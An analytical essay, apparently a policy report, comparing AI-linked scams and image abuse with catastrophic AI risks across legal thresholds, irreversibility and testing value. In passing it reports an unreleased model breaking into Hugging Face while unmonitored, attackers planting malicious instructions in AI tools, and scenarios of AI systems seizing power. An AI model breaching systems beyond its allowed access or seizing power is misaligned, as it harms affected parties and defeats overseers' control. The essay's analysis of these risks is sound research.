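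This wording excludes almost all scams. Complaints to the FBI that mention AI average about $40,000 in losses. Some 25,000 scams of that size would cost $1 billion, but none would come close to the threshold alone. Losses in these complaints totaled $893 million in 2025. If they grow by 25 percent, the 2026 total will be about $1.1 billion, and under the laws it will still count as thousands of small incidents. Hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. A theft like that would pass the threshold if a frontier model carried it out without meaningful human oversight.

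The requirement that no human meaningfully supervises the model also excludes most scams. California and Illinois both include "theft by false pretense", which covers fraud, but a criminal who uses a chatbot to write messages is still directing the theft. An AI agent that found victims, talked to them and collected the money by itself could meet the requirement, but it would still be unclear whether its thefts were one incident or thousands.

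Neither California nor Illinois defines "incident". Suppose someone tells an AI agent to make money from strangers and leaves it running for a year, and it defrauds 25,000 people. That could count as one incident, because one instruction caused every theft, or as 25,000, because each victim lost money separately. Reinsurance contracts often avoid this problem with an "hours clause", which treats all the damage from a storm within a set period, such as 72 hours, as one event.

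A badly defined event can lead to expensive disputes. After hijackers destroyed the World Trade Center in 2001, the leaseholder and his insurers disagreed over whether the two plane crashes counted as one occurrence or two. The insurance covered about $3.5 billion per occurrence. In 2004, one jury decided that most of the insurers in its case owed for one occurrence, and another jury decided that nine other insurers owed for two because they had agreed to different terms.

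Without the single-incident wording, almost any successful product could pass a yearly threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, as the vehicles of every large car maker would. A frontier developer might pass the monetary threshold just as easily. If one company's model contributed materially to a tenth of AI-linked scam losses, its share would be $1.9 to $5.3 billion a year (arithmetic). A legislature that wants developers to concentrate on disasters therefore has a practical reason to count harm by single incident, though it could also set a higher yearly threshold.

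The wording affects what governments learn as well as what developers test. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in Illinois. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, along with certain cases of model theft, loss of control and deception by a model. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of these incidents from 2027. Even if AI-enabled fraud doubled, the summary could show no change. Other laws still protect victims of fraud and image abuse, but these Acts don't require developers to measure how much their models add to either.

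### Thresholds without an event

OpenAI sets higher thresholds than the states. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition does not mention incidents or give a period over which to count the damage. At $19 to $53 billion a year, AI-linked scams would reach $200 billion in about four to eleven years. Taken alone, the definition could cover them, but OpenAI applies other tests before it tracks a risk, including whether the harm is instantaneous or irremediable.

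To limit risk, a definition of severe harm also needs a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum probability and severity of harm it will accept. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. OpenAI's numbers are more precise, but they don't show whether the company would accept a 1 percent chance of such harm, or whether a decade of smaller losses would count as severe harm.

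| Rule or scale | People | Money | How harm counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Single incident |
| Earlier New York bill | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | No single-incident condition |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No event or period stated |
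| Delphi study | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion | Five-year horizon, event or total not stated |

The Delphi study faced the same problem. After six experts tested its scale while thinking aloud, Saeri and colleagues raised their financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion. They did this because estimates already put the damage from some AI risks above $10 billion a year. They also noted that work on global catastrophes tends to use a threshold of at least $100 billion.

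The change is reasonable if "catastrophic" means an event unlike anything that happens now, since a category that already included current losses would not identify such events. It is harder to defend if the scale measures total harm, because existing losses above $10 billion a year are then evidence that a risk is severe, and moving the threshold hides that evidence. Saeri and colleagues also left the "severe" level ending at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no level. The whole range of $19 to $53 billion for a year of AI-linked scams falls into this gap.

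### Separate registers for acute and chronic risks

The UK government keeps acute and chronic risks in separate documents. Its National Risk Register covers acute risks, events such as terrorist attacks, floods and pandemics that could require an emergency response. For each one, officials estimate the likelihood and impact of a reasonable worst-case scenario. Chronic risks are continuing problems that gradually damage the economy, communities or national security. The 2023 register named AI among the chronic risks, and in July 2025 the government published a *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

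The two kinds of harm suit separate lists because they call for different information. An emergency planner needs to know how likely a flood is and how many people it could displace. Fraud happens every day, so officials need to know how large it is and whether it is growing. Fraud against individuals in England and Wales costs billions of pounds a year. A single cyberattack that caused the same loss in one afternoon would belong on the register of acute risks.

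Keeping the lists apart also makes risks harder to compare. An official choosing between a stockpile of protective equipment and a fraud-prevention team will find the pandemic on one list and the fraud on the other, with no common measure of their size. Some AI risks could also move from one list to the other. Scammers' use of voice cloning is a chronic problem, but if criminals used it to impersonate thousands of bank officials on the same morning and started a run on the banks, the government would face an emergency.

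## Giving extra weight to harm that cannot be undone

Losing $1,000 for a month is better than losing it for good, yet the totals so far count both as $1,000. Economists have argued for giving permanent harm more weight because a choice that rules out other choices has a hidden downside. Philosophers who study human extinction have also argued for it, because a loss nobody can recover from is a different kind of loss.

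### The value of keeping a choice open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the economists' argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. Their typical case is a proposal to build on a wild valley. Building is permanent, but a government that leaves the valley alone can still build next year, when it may know more about what the valley is worth. Arrow and Fisher called the value of keeping that choice "quasi-option value", and it exists even for a government that does not mind taking risks. Henry showed that a planner who replaces each uncertain benefit with its average will choose the permanent option too often.

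AI developers face a similar choice when they decide whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing brings $10 billion of benefits a year for two years, and that there is a 10 percent chance criminals can use the model to cause $150 billion of damage in the second year. Suppose also that researchers will know by the start of that year whether criminals can do this.

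Publishing now brings $20 billion in benefits and an expected loss of $15 billion, so it is worth $5 billion. Never publishing is worth nothing, so a developer who compared only these two options would publish. But the developer could also wait a year and publish only if the model turns out to be safe. That gives a 90 percent chance of one year's benefits, which is worth $9 billion. Waiting is the best choice even though it gives up a year of benefits.

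Waiting would lose its advantage if the developer could withdraw the model. It could then release the model at once, collect $10 billion in the first year and withdraw it in the second if the danger proved real, for an expected $19 billion. Waiting is also a poor choice if research reveals little in the meantime. If research detects a dangerous model only half the time, waiting is worth $2 billion, less than publishing now. On these figures, waiting is better only if research detects more than about 71 percent of dangerous models.

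All these figures are ordinary expected values, and the $9 billion appears once the developer treats waiting as a choice. A yearly total of scam losses doesn't include it, and neither does a probability multiplied by a death toll, because neither describes a decision.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a policy of this type. The company pauses training or holds back a model, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The option value is probably smaller than in the example, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. But it cannot undo an attack, and companies sometimes learn of a danger only after it causes harm. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company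 was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

### Sunstein's version and his doubts

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the argument to regulation in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, a government should pay something extra to avoid an irreversible harm while it learns more, much as an investor pays for the option to buy a share later. Under a second principle, for catastrophes, regulators should count very unlikely disasters at their full expected value, including the harm that spreads when people panic or markets fail, and consider paying a further premium, as people do for insurance.

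Sunstein doubts that irreversibility alone can settle much. Every loss is literally permanent because the past can't be changed, so a regulator must still decide which permanent losses are serious enough to count. Precautions can cause permanent losses too. A country that replaces its power stations can't get the money back if the danger turns out to be small. A model that a developer holds back for a year might have helped to find a drug, and patients who die that year without the drug lose as much as the victims of an attack would.

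These doubts matter little where one choice is plainly harder to reverse than the other, as publishing a model's weights is harder to reverse than withholding them. They matter more where both choices could lead to deaths, because the regulator then has to compare two permanent losses and must again estimate the size and probability of each.

### Losses with no recovery

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord argue that some losses differ in kind from others. Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which Kasirzadeh quotes, covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. Ord's shorter version is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Bales (2025) adopts Ord's definition in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* and notes that Ord's examples include a collapse of civilisation without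 recovery and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship.

The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the difference by comparing a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the first would kill 7.92 billion and the second 80 million more, which makes the second only about 1 percent worse by number of deaths. Parfit thought it was far worse, because survivors of the first war could rebuild, whereas the second would end human history. How much worse depends on the value of future generations, as discussed in the comparison by expected value.

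Extinction is also the extreme case of Arrow and Fisher's argument, because nobody would be left to use what researchers might have learned. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that other dangerous industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, but AI developers cannot count on doing the same if a single accident could be irreversible or global.

The difference between recoverable and unrecoverable disasters is less sharp than it looks, because nobody can be sure whether survivors would recover. If a war killed 99 percent of people and the rest had a 95 percent chance of rebuilding, there would be a 5 percent chance that the loss was permanent. On that view, any disaster should get extra weight in proportion to the chance that it prevents recovery. For many catastrophes that chance is very small. COVID-19, for example, killed well over the one million people that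 the Delphi panel set as its threshold for a catastrophe, but it did not threaten humanity's long-term potential.

### The "instantaneous or irremediable" test

Two developers use a related idea to choose which risks their frontier safety frameworks cover. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* requires outcomes to be plausible, catastrophic, impossible to achieve today without general-purpose AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Meta defines the last criterion as harm that is "immediately felt, or inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". The company announced the current version in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

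OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies almost the same test, requiring that severe harms are "immediately felt, or are inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures ...". In a footnote, OpenAI credits Meta's earlier framework with helping to inform the criteria. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, so the wording may soon change. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold.

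The criterion differs from Bostrom's and Ord's idea of a loss without recovery because a harm can meet it without being permanent. The first half covers immediate harm, even if everyone recovers from it. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion in one day would qualify even if companies repaired all the damage within a year. The second half covers harm that comes later but that nobody can stop, such as deaths from a pathogen that has already spread widely. Both halves concern how little chance people have to step in.

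Because the definition joins its two conditions with "or", a slow harm can also qualify if it has no remedy. But Meta adds that some catastrophic harms may fall outside the framework because they "unfold gradually" or are partly remediable, and it leaves these to its other safety processes. A slow, irreparable loss of trust in elections would meet the definition, yet Meta's comment suggests the company might exclude it for being gradual.

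Meta's list still includes one everyday harm. Its cybersecurity outcomes cover large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss" from long-running fraud, extortion and scams with many victims. Such scams take weeks and reach victims on different days, so together they are not instantaneous. They fit the criterion if each theft counts as immediate, or if "irremediable" refers to victims who never get their money back. Either reading would also admit other everyday harms that were large enough and impossible on that scale without AI.

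Whether anyone can remedy a harm also depends on how soon they notice it. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model, and that it adds about 20 percent to the computing needed. A company with such monitoring might stop an attack that another company would discover only after the damage was done.

### Permanent for a person and permanent for a society

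How much extra weight a harm gets for being irreversible depends on whether we consider the recovery of individuals or of society. A retired woman who loses her savings to a scammer may never get them back, though her country is hardly affected. A country can rebuild after an epidemic that killed a million people, even though the deaths are permanent.

Many everyday harms are permanent for the people who suffer them. In two-thirds of the scams in Gallup's survey, the victim recovered nothing. Fake sexual images can resurface years later, and suicides after extortion are final. A bank or a government could restore a scam victim's savings, so that loss is permanent only if nobody repays her, but no payment can remove an image from the phones of people who saved it.

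The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights consider whether harm to people can be undone. In the UN human rights office's guide, a harm is irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore the people affected to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before. The Principles give priority to the most severe harms and to those "where delayed response would make them irremediable". This is similar to the economists' argument, applied to one victim. A platform may prevent most copies of a fake nude by removing it within an hour, but probably not if it takes a week. A bank can refund a scam victim next month as easily as today, although the stolen money becomes harder to trace.

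The table gives a rough classification of the harms in this comparison.

| Harm | Remedy for the victims | Recovery for society |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen savings | Possible but rare | Yes |
| Fake sexual image | Partial, because copies survive | Yes |
| Suicide after extortion | None | Yes |
| $100 billion cyberattack without deaths | Mostly possible | Yes |
| Pandemic that kills a million people | None for the dead | Very likely |
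| Human extinction | None | No |

Giving extra weight to losses that victims cannot recover changes the main comparison only slightly. If each permanently lost dollar counts triple, and two-thirds of the money lost to AI-linked scams is gone for good, the yearly harm from those scams rises from $19–53 billion to $44–124 billion. The expected harm from a 4.7 percent yearly chance of a million deaths triples from $470 billion to $1.41 trillion, because every death is permanent. It therefore goes from 9–25 times the harm from scams to 11–32 times. The weighting makes a larger difference when scams are compared with a $100 billion cyberattack that causes no deaths and only repairable damage. The harm from scams rises from 4–11 times the attack's expected harm to 9–26 times.

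Weighting harm by how well society can recover gives no extra weight to scams and very little to a pandemic that kills a million people. Almost all the extra weight goes to extinction and permanent collapse. The tournament forecasters and the concerned and sceptical groups gave these outcomes much lower probabilities than the Delphi panel gave its broader kinds of catastrophe.

Society can also lose its ability to stop an everyday harm. X restricted Grok's image tool within days. No company could do that for an image model whose weights are public, because anyone with a copy can go on making fake nudes. Publishing such a model is as permanent as publishing one that could help with weapons, though the possible losses are smaller. The economists' argument for waiting therefore applies to some everyday harms too.

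### How small harms could lead to collapse

Everyday harms would matter more if they weakened society's ability to recover from other shocks, which is the core of Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. In this scenario, AI systems first cause small, separate disruptions, such as a wave of deepfakes, stolen data or errors in automated trading. The disruptions spread through the links between economic, political and military systems and make one another worse. Each leaves society less able to correct the next. Eventually a shock that society could once have absorbed sets off failures that spread from one system to another, causing a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

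A simple model with invented numbers shows when small harms could add up to a collapse. Suppose AI adds 2 points of damage to institutions every year, society repairs a tenth of the accumulated damage each year, and collapse becomes possible at 25 points. The damage levels off at 20 points, where yearly repairs equal the new damage. If society repaired only a twentieth each year, the damage would head towards 40 points and pass 25 in the twentieth year. Small harms therefore cause a collapse only if repair is slow or slows as the damage grows. Kasirzadeh expects society's ability to correct itself to decline in this way. She acknowledges that researchers still need to model these feedback effects and check the models against historical data and experiments.

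Her example is set in 2040, when AI has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust the news or each other cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

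The cyberattack in this story blacks out three continents, which would count as a catastrophe under every threshold discussed so far, even in a healthy society. The story therefore gives more support to the claim that everyday harms would worsen a catastrophe than to the claim that they could turn a small shock into one. Much of the damage before the attack comes from lost jobs and mass surveillance, which are not among the everyday harms compared here.

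Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, develops a similar idea that he calls a polycrisis. It consists of three claims: that AI will cause several different harms, that these will do much more damage together than they would separately, and that the combined damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to keep up with, and that AI agents do not pursue their goals without limit. His argument therefore does not start from a superintelligence that seizes power.

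Bales describes four ways harms could reduce a society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies could use up money, attention and staff, as COVID-19 did at its peaks, when Britain's health services had little spare capacity. Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and lose interest in fixing it. Disinformation could leave people unable to agree on what the problem is. Scams and fake images would contribute mostly to the second, by occupying police and banks, and to the fourth, by making people doubt what they see.

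Bales then describes three routes from a weakened society to a permanent loss. A few people or states could gain lasting control, institutions could hand over so many decisions to AI that nobody can take them back, or AI systems could seize power more easily than they could from a healthy society. He calls all three speculative and claims only that the model is plausible enough to deserve study. He also notes that one harm can reduce others, as when a dramatic accident leads to rules that prevent other accidents.

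### Evidence that scams and fakes weaken institutions

Everyday harm gains weight in this way only if three conditions hold. First, AI-linked scams and fake images must reduce trust or the capacity of institutions more than scams without AI would have. Second, the damage must last. Third, it must make a catastrophe more likely or harder to contain. There is some evidence for the first condition, little for the second and almost none for the third.

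Some people become warier after a scam, and the surveys found that some victims cut their spending or avoid real shops. Fake videos can have a similar effect. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The fakes were more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to deceive them, and uncertain viewers trusted news on social media less. But participants answered questions straight after watching one video, so the experiment can't show whether the loss of trust lasts.

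Fakes may also help people deny the truth. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians could gain support by calling a true scandal misinformation. In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, the tactic raised support when people had read about the scandal but did little when they had seen it on video. Most people still believed video at the time. They could stop believing it as fake videos improve, and losing this source of evidence would make it harder for a society to hold officials to account.

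Effects on institutions are harder to find. Bales notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, including campaigns that undermine democratic processes. But the company calls its approach exploratory and believes monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. A developer that relies on monitoring would probably learn about slow damage to institutions only after it had begun.

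Fraud has brought down a government at least once. In *The Rise and Fall of Albania's Pyramid Schemes* (2000), Christopher Jarvis of the International Monetary Fund reports that about two-thirds of Albanians put money into schemes that paid early investors with later investors' deposits. At their peak, the schemes' debts equaled almost half of the country's GDP. When the schemes failed in 1997, people rioted, the government fell, and about 2,000 people died in the violence that followed. These events fit the accumulative pattern well, since they involved many private losses, weak institutions, a trigger and a collapse.

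But Albania recovered. It held elections within months, an international force helped restore order, and the economy was growing again the next year. The scale was also very different. Gallup's estimate of $68 billion for all scams against American adults, with or without AI, comes to about 0.2 percent of American GDP a year.

In reply to the objection that societies usually recover, Kasirzadeh notes that the modern world is far more connected than any past civilisation. COVID-19, for example, disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Past recoveries may therefore be a poor guide, since societies in trouble have often relied on help from unaffected places. But the pandemic is weak evidence for permanent collapse, because world output passed its pre-pandemic level in 2021, and the same connections helped companies develop and distribute vaccines quickly. People also adapt to scams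 and fakes. Banks add checks, platforms change their rules, and companies learn to confirm payment requests by calling back.

### What a gradual route would add to expected harm

If everyday harms make a catastrophe more likely, they also cause indirect expected harm, equal to the increase in probability multiplied by the size of the catastrophe. The catastrophe that kills a million people has an expected harm of $470 billion a year. If AI-linked scams made it 4 percent more likely, raising its yearly probability from 4.7 to about 4.9 percent, their indirect harm would equal the lowest estimate of their direct harm, $19 billion. To match the highest estimate, $53 billion, they would have to make it about 11 percent more likely.

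If the outcome were extinction, a much smaller increase in risk would be enough, even without counting future lives. At $10 million for each of the 8 billion people alive now, scams would cause another $53 billion of expected harm if they raised the yearly chance of extinction by about 1 in 1.5 million. That increase would be too small to measure.

The gradual route, in which everyday harms weaken institutions and make catastrophe more likely, strengthens the case for reducing everyday harm, but it would reverse the ranking only if the effect were very large. This indirect harm is already part of catastrophe's expected harm, so any amount added to everyday harm should be subtracted from catastrophe's total. If a quarter of the panel's 4.7 percent probability depended on institutions that everyday harms had weakened, about $118 billion would move from catastrophe to everyday harm, leaving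 everyday harm at $137 to $171 billion and catastrophe at about $353 billion. By the same calculation, the two would be equal only if everyday harms were responsible for between 44 and 48 percent of the probability.

Moving the indirect harm across also avoids counting it twice. The panel's experts were free to consider weak institutions, so their estimates may already include these effects and, if so, should not be raised again to account for them.

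## What frontier assessment should cover under each weighting

Each weighting ranks the harms differently by size, but a developer cannot decide which to test for from size alone. Even a test for a very large harm helps prevent it only if the result leads someone to act differently and that action works.

### What a test is worth

The value of a test is the harm at stake, times the chance that the result changes a decision, times the share of the harm that the new decision averts. The comparisons so far have estimated only the harm at stake. The examples below start from those estimates and use invented figures for the other two factors.

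A laboratory trial can measure how much a new model helps beginners make a pathogen. At the Delphi panel's probability, a catastrophe that kills a million people has an expected harm of $470 billion a year. Suppose a tenth of that, $47 billion, comes from bioweapons that this model could help someone make. Suppose also that the trial has a 5 percent chance of leading the developer to strengthen its safeguards, and that stronger safeguards would avert only 20 percent of the $47 billion, since some attackers would switch to another model or manage without one. The trial is then worth $470 million a year.

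The same model could also be tested on how persuasively it writes scam messages. If it contributes to a tenth of AI-linked scam losses, the harm at stake is $1.9 to $5.3 billion a year. The developer already knows that language models can write such messages, so the chance that the result changes its plans may be only 2 percent. Most scammers would switch to another model if the developer restricted this one, so suppose a restriction averts 5 percent of the losses. The test is then worth $1.9 to $5.3 million a year, and the bioweapons trial is worth 90 to 250 times as much. The difference in the harm at stake accounts for a factor of 9 to 25. The chance of changing the developer's plans and the share of harm averted together account for the remaining factor of ten.

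Other assumptions reverse the ranking. If the developer applies its strictest biological safeguards to every new model as a precaution, so that the trial has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing anything, the trial's value falls to $9.4 million. If the scam test also checks whether the model's fraud safeguards work, and the developer will repair any fault before release, the test becomes more valuable. With a 50 percent chance of finding a fault and a repair that averts 10 percent of the losses, it is worth $95 to $265 million, or 10 to 28 times as much as the trial.

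A test is worth running if its value exceeds its cost, including any benefits lost when a wrong result holds back a safe model. Even on the first set of figures, the scam test would be worthwhile at any cost below $1.9 million. The two tests compete little for specialists, because a fraud investigator can't replace a virologist in a laboratory trial. They compete more directly for computing time, the weeks before a release and senior staff's attention.

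Outsiders can rarely judge how likely a test result is to change a decision. Stelling and colleagues found that most frontier safety frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as significant as pausing development. A company that has not said what it will do if a model fails a test has given no reason to think the test will affect its decisions, however large the harm.

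### Whether scams need frontier models

Scammers may not need the newest models. In the 2024 phishing experiment, AI-written emails did as well as those written by human experts, and anyone can now download models at least as capable as the ones it used. If a free model gets 54 clicks per 100 emails and a new model gets 60, scammers denied the new model would use the free one and lose 6 of every 60 clicks. Withholding the new model would therefore avert at most 10 percent of the harm from those emails.

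Most other everyday harms depend even less on the newest models. Nudify apps do only one thing, and the best-documented discrimination came from software much simpler than a chatbot. This fits Hoffmann's finding that harm has been only weakly related to capability. A company could test its frontier models thoroughly for all these harms and still not prevent most of the harm.

The argument is weaker for scams that criminals cannot yet automate, such as long investment scams. A model that could, without supervision, find victims, keep up hundreds of friendships and collect the money would make these scams far cheaper to run. Nobody can be sure before testing whether a new model can do this, so testing for it is more likely to change a decision than testing whether the model can write a phishing email.

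Frontier companies also matter because so many people use their products. Grok produced millions of sexualised images because X had made it available to a very large audience. For harms like this, testers need to examine the product as people will use it, because a test of the underlying model could miss the problem.

### Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

A test before release can show whether a model will help with a scam, but not how many people will ask. A company that runs the model on its own servers can learn that by monitoring how people use it. Everyday harms are frequent, so monitoring soon produces evidence, and the company can change its safeguards before most of the harm has happened. That doesn't work for a catastrophe, because the first case could kill a million people.

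*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, sorts responses on this principle. It recommends rapid response for harms that spread fast but stay local in each instance, and testing before release for harms that are urgent, widespread and hard to reverse. It recommends long-term monitoring for harms that build up slowly and routine management for the rest. Under this scheme, most scams call for rapid response, discrimination for long-term monitoring, and an engineered pandemic for testing before release. The contributors set no numerical thresholds, and they note that risks of the same kind can need different responses.

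Williams and Scurrell argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) that one-off tests miss harms that take months to build up, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They cite the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that attackers inserted malicious instructions into AI tools at more than ninety organisations in 2025. A test before release could not have shown these attacks. They propose that outside bodies combine automated simulations, expert attempts to break the safeguards, and monitoring after release.

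They also argue that developers test their models as if every user were a typical adult. Of the five traits they use to explain who gets hurt, such as the ability to judge what an AI system is, four put people over 65 at higher risk. This matters for scams, because older victims lose the most in the FBI's figures. A model could pass a scam test on young volunteers and still deceive older people.

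Monitoring has its own weaknesses. Suppose 1 in 100,000 conversations involves a scam, and a filter catches 99 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. In 10 million conversations, the filter would flag 99 of the 100 scams along with about 100,000 innocent conversations. Only about one flag in a thousand would be right, so staff would need other evidence, such as many accounts sharing a payment card. Reading conversations to find scams also reduces users' privacy somewhat. And a developer can't monitor a model that people have downloaded and run themselves.

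For image abuse, testing before release is more useful than monitoring. Testers can ask a system to undress a person in a photograph and see at once whether it complies. X's restrictions on Grok came too late for people whose pictures it had already altered and posted. For discrimination, developers can test a model on matched CVs before release, as the hiring experiment did. They can't see which applicants an employer later rejects, so the employer has to check that.

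Governments often learn little from what companies find. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A bank in one country may therefore not hear about a fraud method that an AI company has already spotted in another.

### Who else can act

The share of harm that a developer can avert also depends on who else can stop it. A scammer has to reach the victim through a telephone network, email service or social media platform, and move the money through a bank or cryptocurrency exchange. Any of these companies can block the scam without knowing which model wrote the message. Such blocking may explain part of the fall in Australian scam losses since 2022.

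Fewer organisations could stop an engineered pandemic than could stop scams. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse dangerous orders, and governments can stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines. But once a pathogen spreads, most of these measures only limit the damage. A developer that keeps its model from helping to create the pathogen acts much earlier, so its role in prevention probably matters more for pandemics than for scams.

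Comparisons of this kind favour having developers test for catastrophic risks, even for someone who thinks the two harms are equally large. Developers are still responsible for acting on everyday harms, because only they can see that one account is writing to hundreds of different victims. Their main contribution there may be to detect misuse and report it to banks and the police.

### Scope under each weighting

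One reasonable cut-off for which harms are large enough to consider is the smallest catastrophe on the Delphi panel's scale, a loss of $100 billion with no deaths. Its expected harm is $4.7 billion a year, and companies already test for cyberattacks that could cause losses of this kind. Under expected value, the table counts a harm as in scope if its expected harm is at least that much. The other columns use the reasoning behind each weighting, so they involve more judgment.

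| Harm | Expected value | Severity for each victim | Event size | Irreversible for victims | Irreversible for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | In, at $19–53 billion a year | Ruinous losses only | Out, unless one agent's thefts count as one event | In for victims who recover nothing | Out |
| Intimate-image abuse | Probably in, at $1–28 billion a year for children in 11 countries | In | Out | In, because copies survive | Out |
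| Harassment | Unknown | Stalking, threats and other severe forms | Out | Mainly suicides | Out |
| Discrimination | In if enough biased systems are in use | In when people lose care, work or homes | Out, unless one system's decisions count as one event | Some cases | Out |
| $100 billion cyberattack, no deaths | In, by definition | Ruinous losses only | In | Mostly out | Out |
| Pandemic that kills a million people | In | In | In | In | Mostly out |
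| Human extinction | In if the yearly chance exceeds about 1 in 17 million | In | In | In | In |

The discrimination entry is based on the hypothetical screening system that caused 100,000 extra rejections a year. A hundred such systems would cause 10 million extra rejections a year, for a total of $4.7 billion if each cost the applicant $470. The extinction entry counts 8 billion lives at $10 million each and leaves out future generations.

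The last column would change if Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis were right. We don't know how much everyday harms would contribute to a collapse, so the hypothesis better supports monitoring how those harms affect institutions than adding a particular test.

Only the event-size weighting includes the cyberattack that kills no one and excludes all four everyday harms. A company that tests for such an attack but not for fraud can't justify the choice by expected value, since fraud has the larger expected harm, or by irreversibility, since companies can mostly repair the damage from a cyberattack. It needs either the event-size weighting or an argument about what tests can achieve, such as that banks are better placed to stop fraud.

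### The case for a wider scope

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the companies that build the strongest models. It lists fraud, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons as misuse that auditors should cover. Auditors would also cover unintended behaviour, information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

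They checked the scope against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. It covered every entry except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as self-driving car incidents, and those that did no very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book. The check is weaker for discrimination, which the database tends to miss. Their definitions of the four categories do not mention it either.

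Widening an audit to include a company's fraud filter is more likely to change a decision than widening a capability test to show again that a model can write a scam email. The auditor can check whether the filter works as the company claims, and the company can fix any faults. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at the whole company, because a model that passes its test can become riskier when staff relax a filter or connect a new tool.

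The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers' frameworks put less emphasis on non-consensual intimate imagery. They may also miss harms that nobody has listed yet. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on set categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. An open-ended search could find new kinds of everyday harm as well as new catastrophic risks.

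*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers describe with recorded harm. The study used a language model to extract risks from model cards, the documents that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face. Malicious use made up 4 percent of the risks in the cards and 17 percent of those in researchers' frameworks, but more than 22 percent of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation accounted for 15 percent of incidents.

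In the same comparison, discrimination and toxic content made up 44 percent of the risks in model cards and 27 percent of incidents, so developers pay plenty of attention to bias. They can measure bias in a model's output without knowing who will use it, whereas fraud depends on a user's intentions, which may explain the difference.

The comparison is only weak evidence about frontier companies. The cards date from July 2024 and cover hundreds of thousands of models, mostly not frontier ones. Of the 64,116 cards with a section on risk, 52,983 still had the template's instructions in place of any risks. A category's share of press incidents also isn't its share of harm. The study shows that developers tend to write down the risks they can see while building a model, and an outside list such as the one Brundage and colleagues propose could correct for that.

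### The case for concentrating on catastrophes

OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks contain the main arguments for a narrow scope. Besides the "instantaneous or irremediable" test, both companies require that a harm be severe and that frontier AI make it newly possible. OpenAI also requires that testers be able to measure the relevant ability. Testing for a harm that fails these conditions may take effort without producing results the company could act on. Both companies also say they have other processes for harms outside their frameworks.

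The condition that a harm be new excludes fewer harms than it appears to. OpenAI asks whether someone could cause the harm at the same scale or cost without frontier AI, and gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of the baseline. Nobody could cheaply write a personal phishing email to each of a million people in 2021. Fraud of that kind would arguably meet this condition, so the condition on severity or speed is the one that excludes it.

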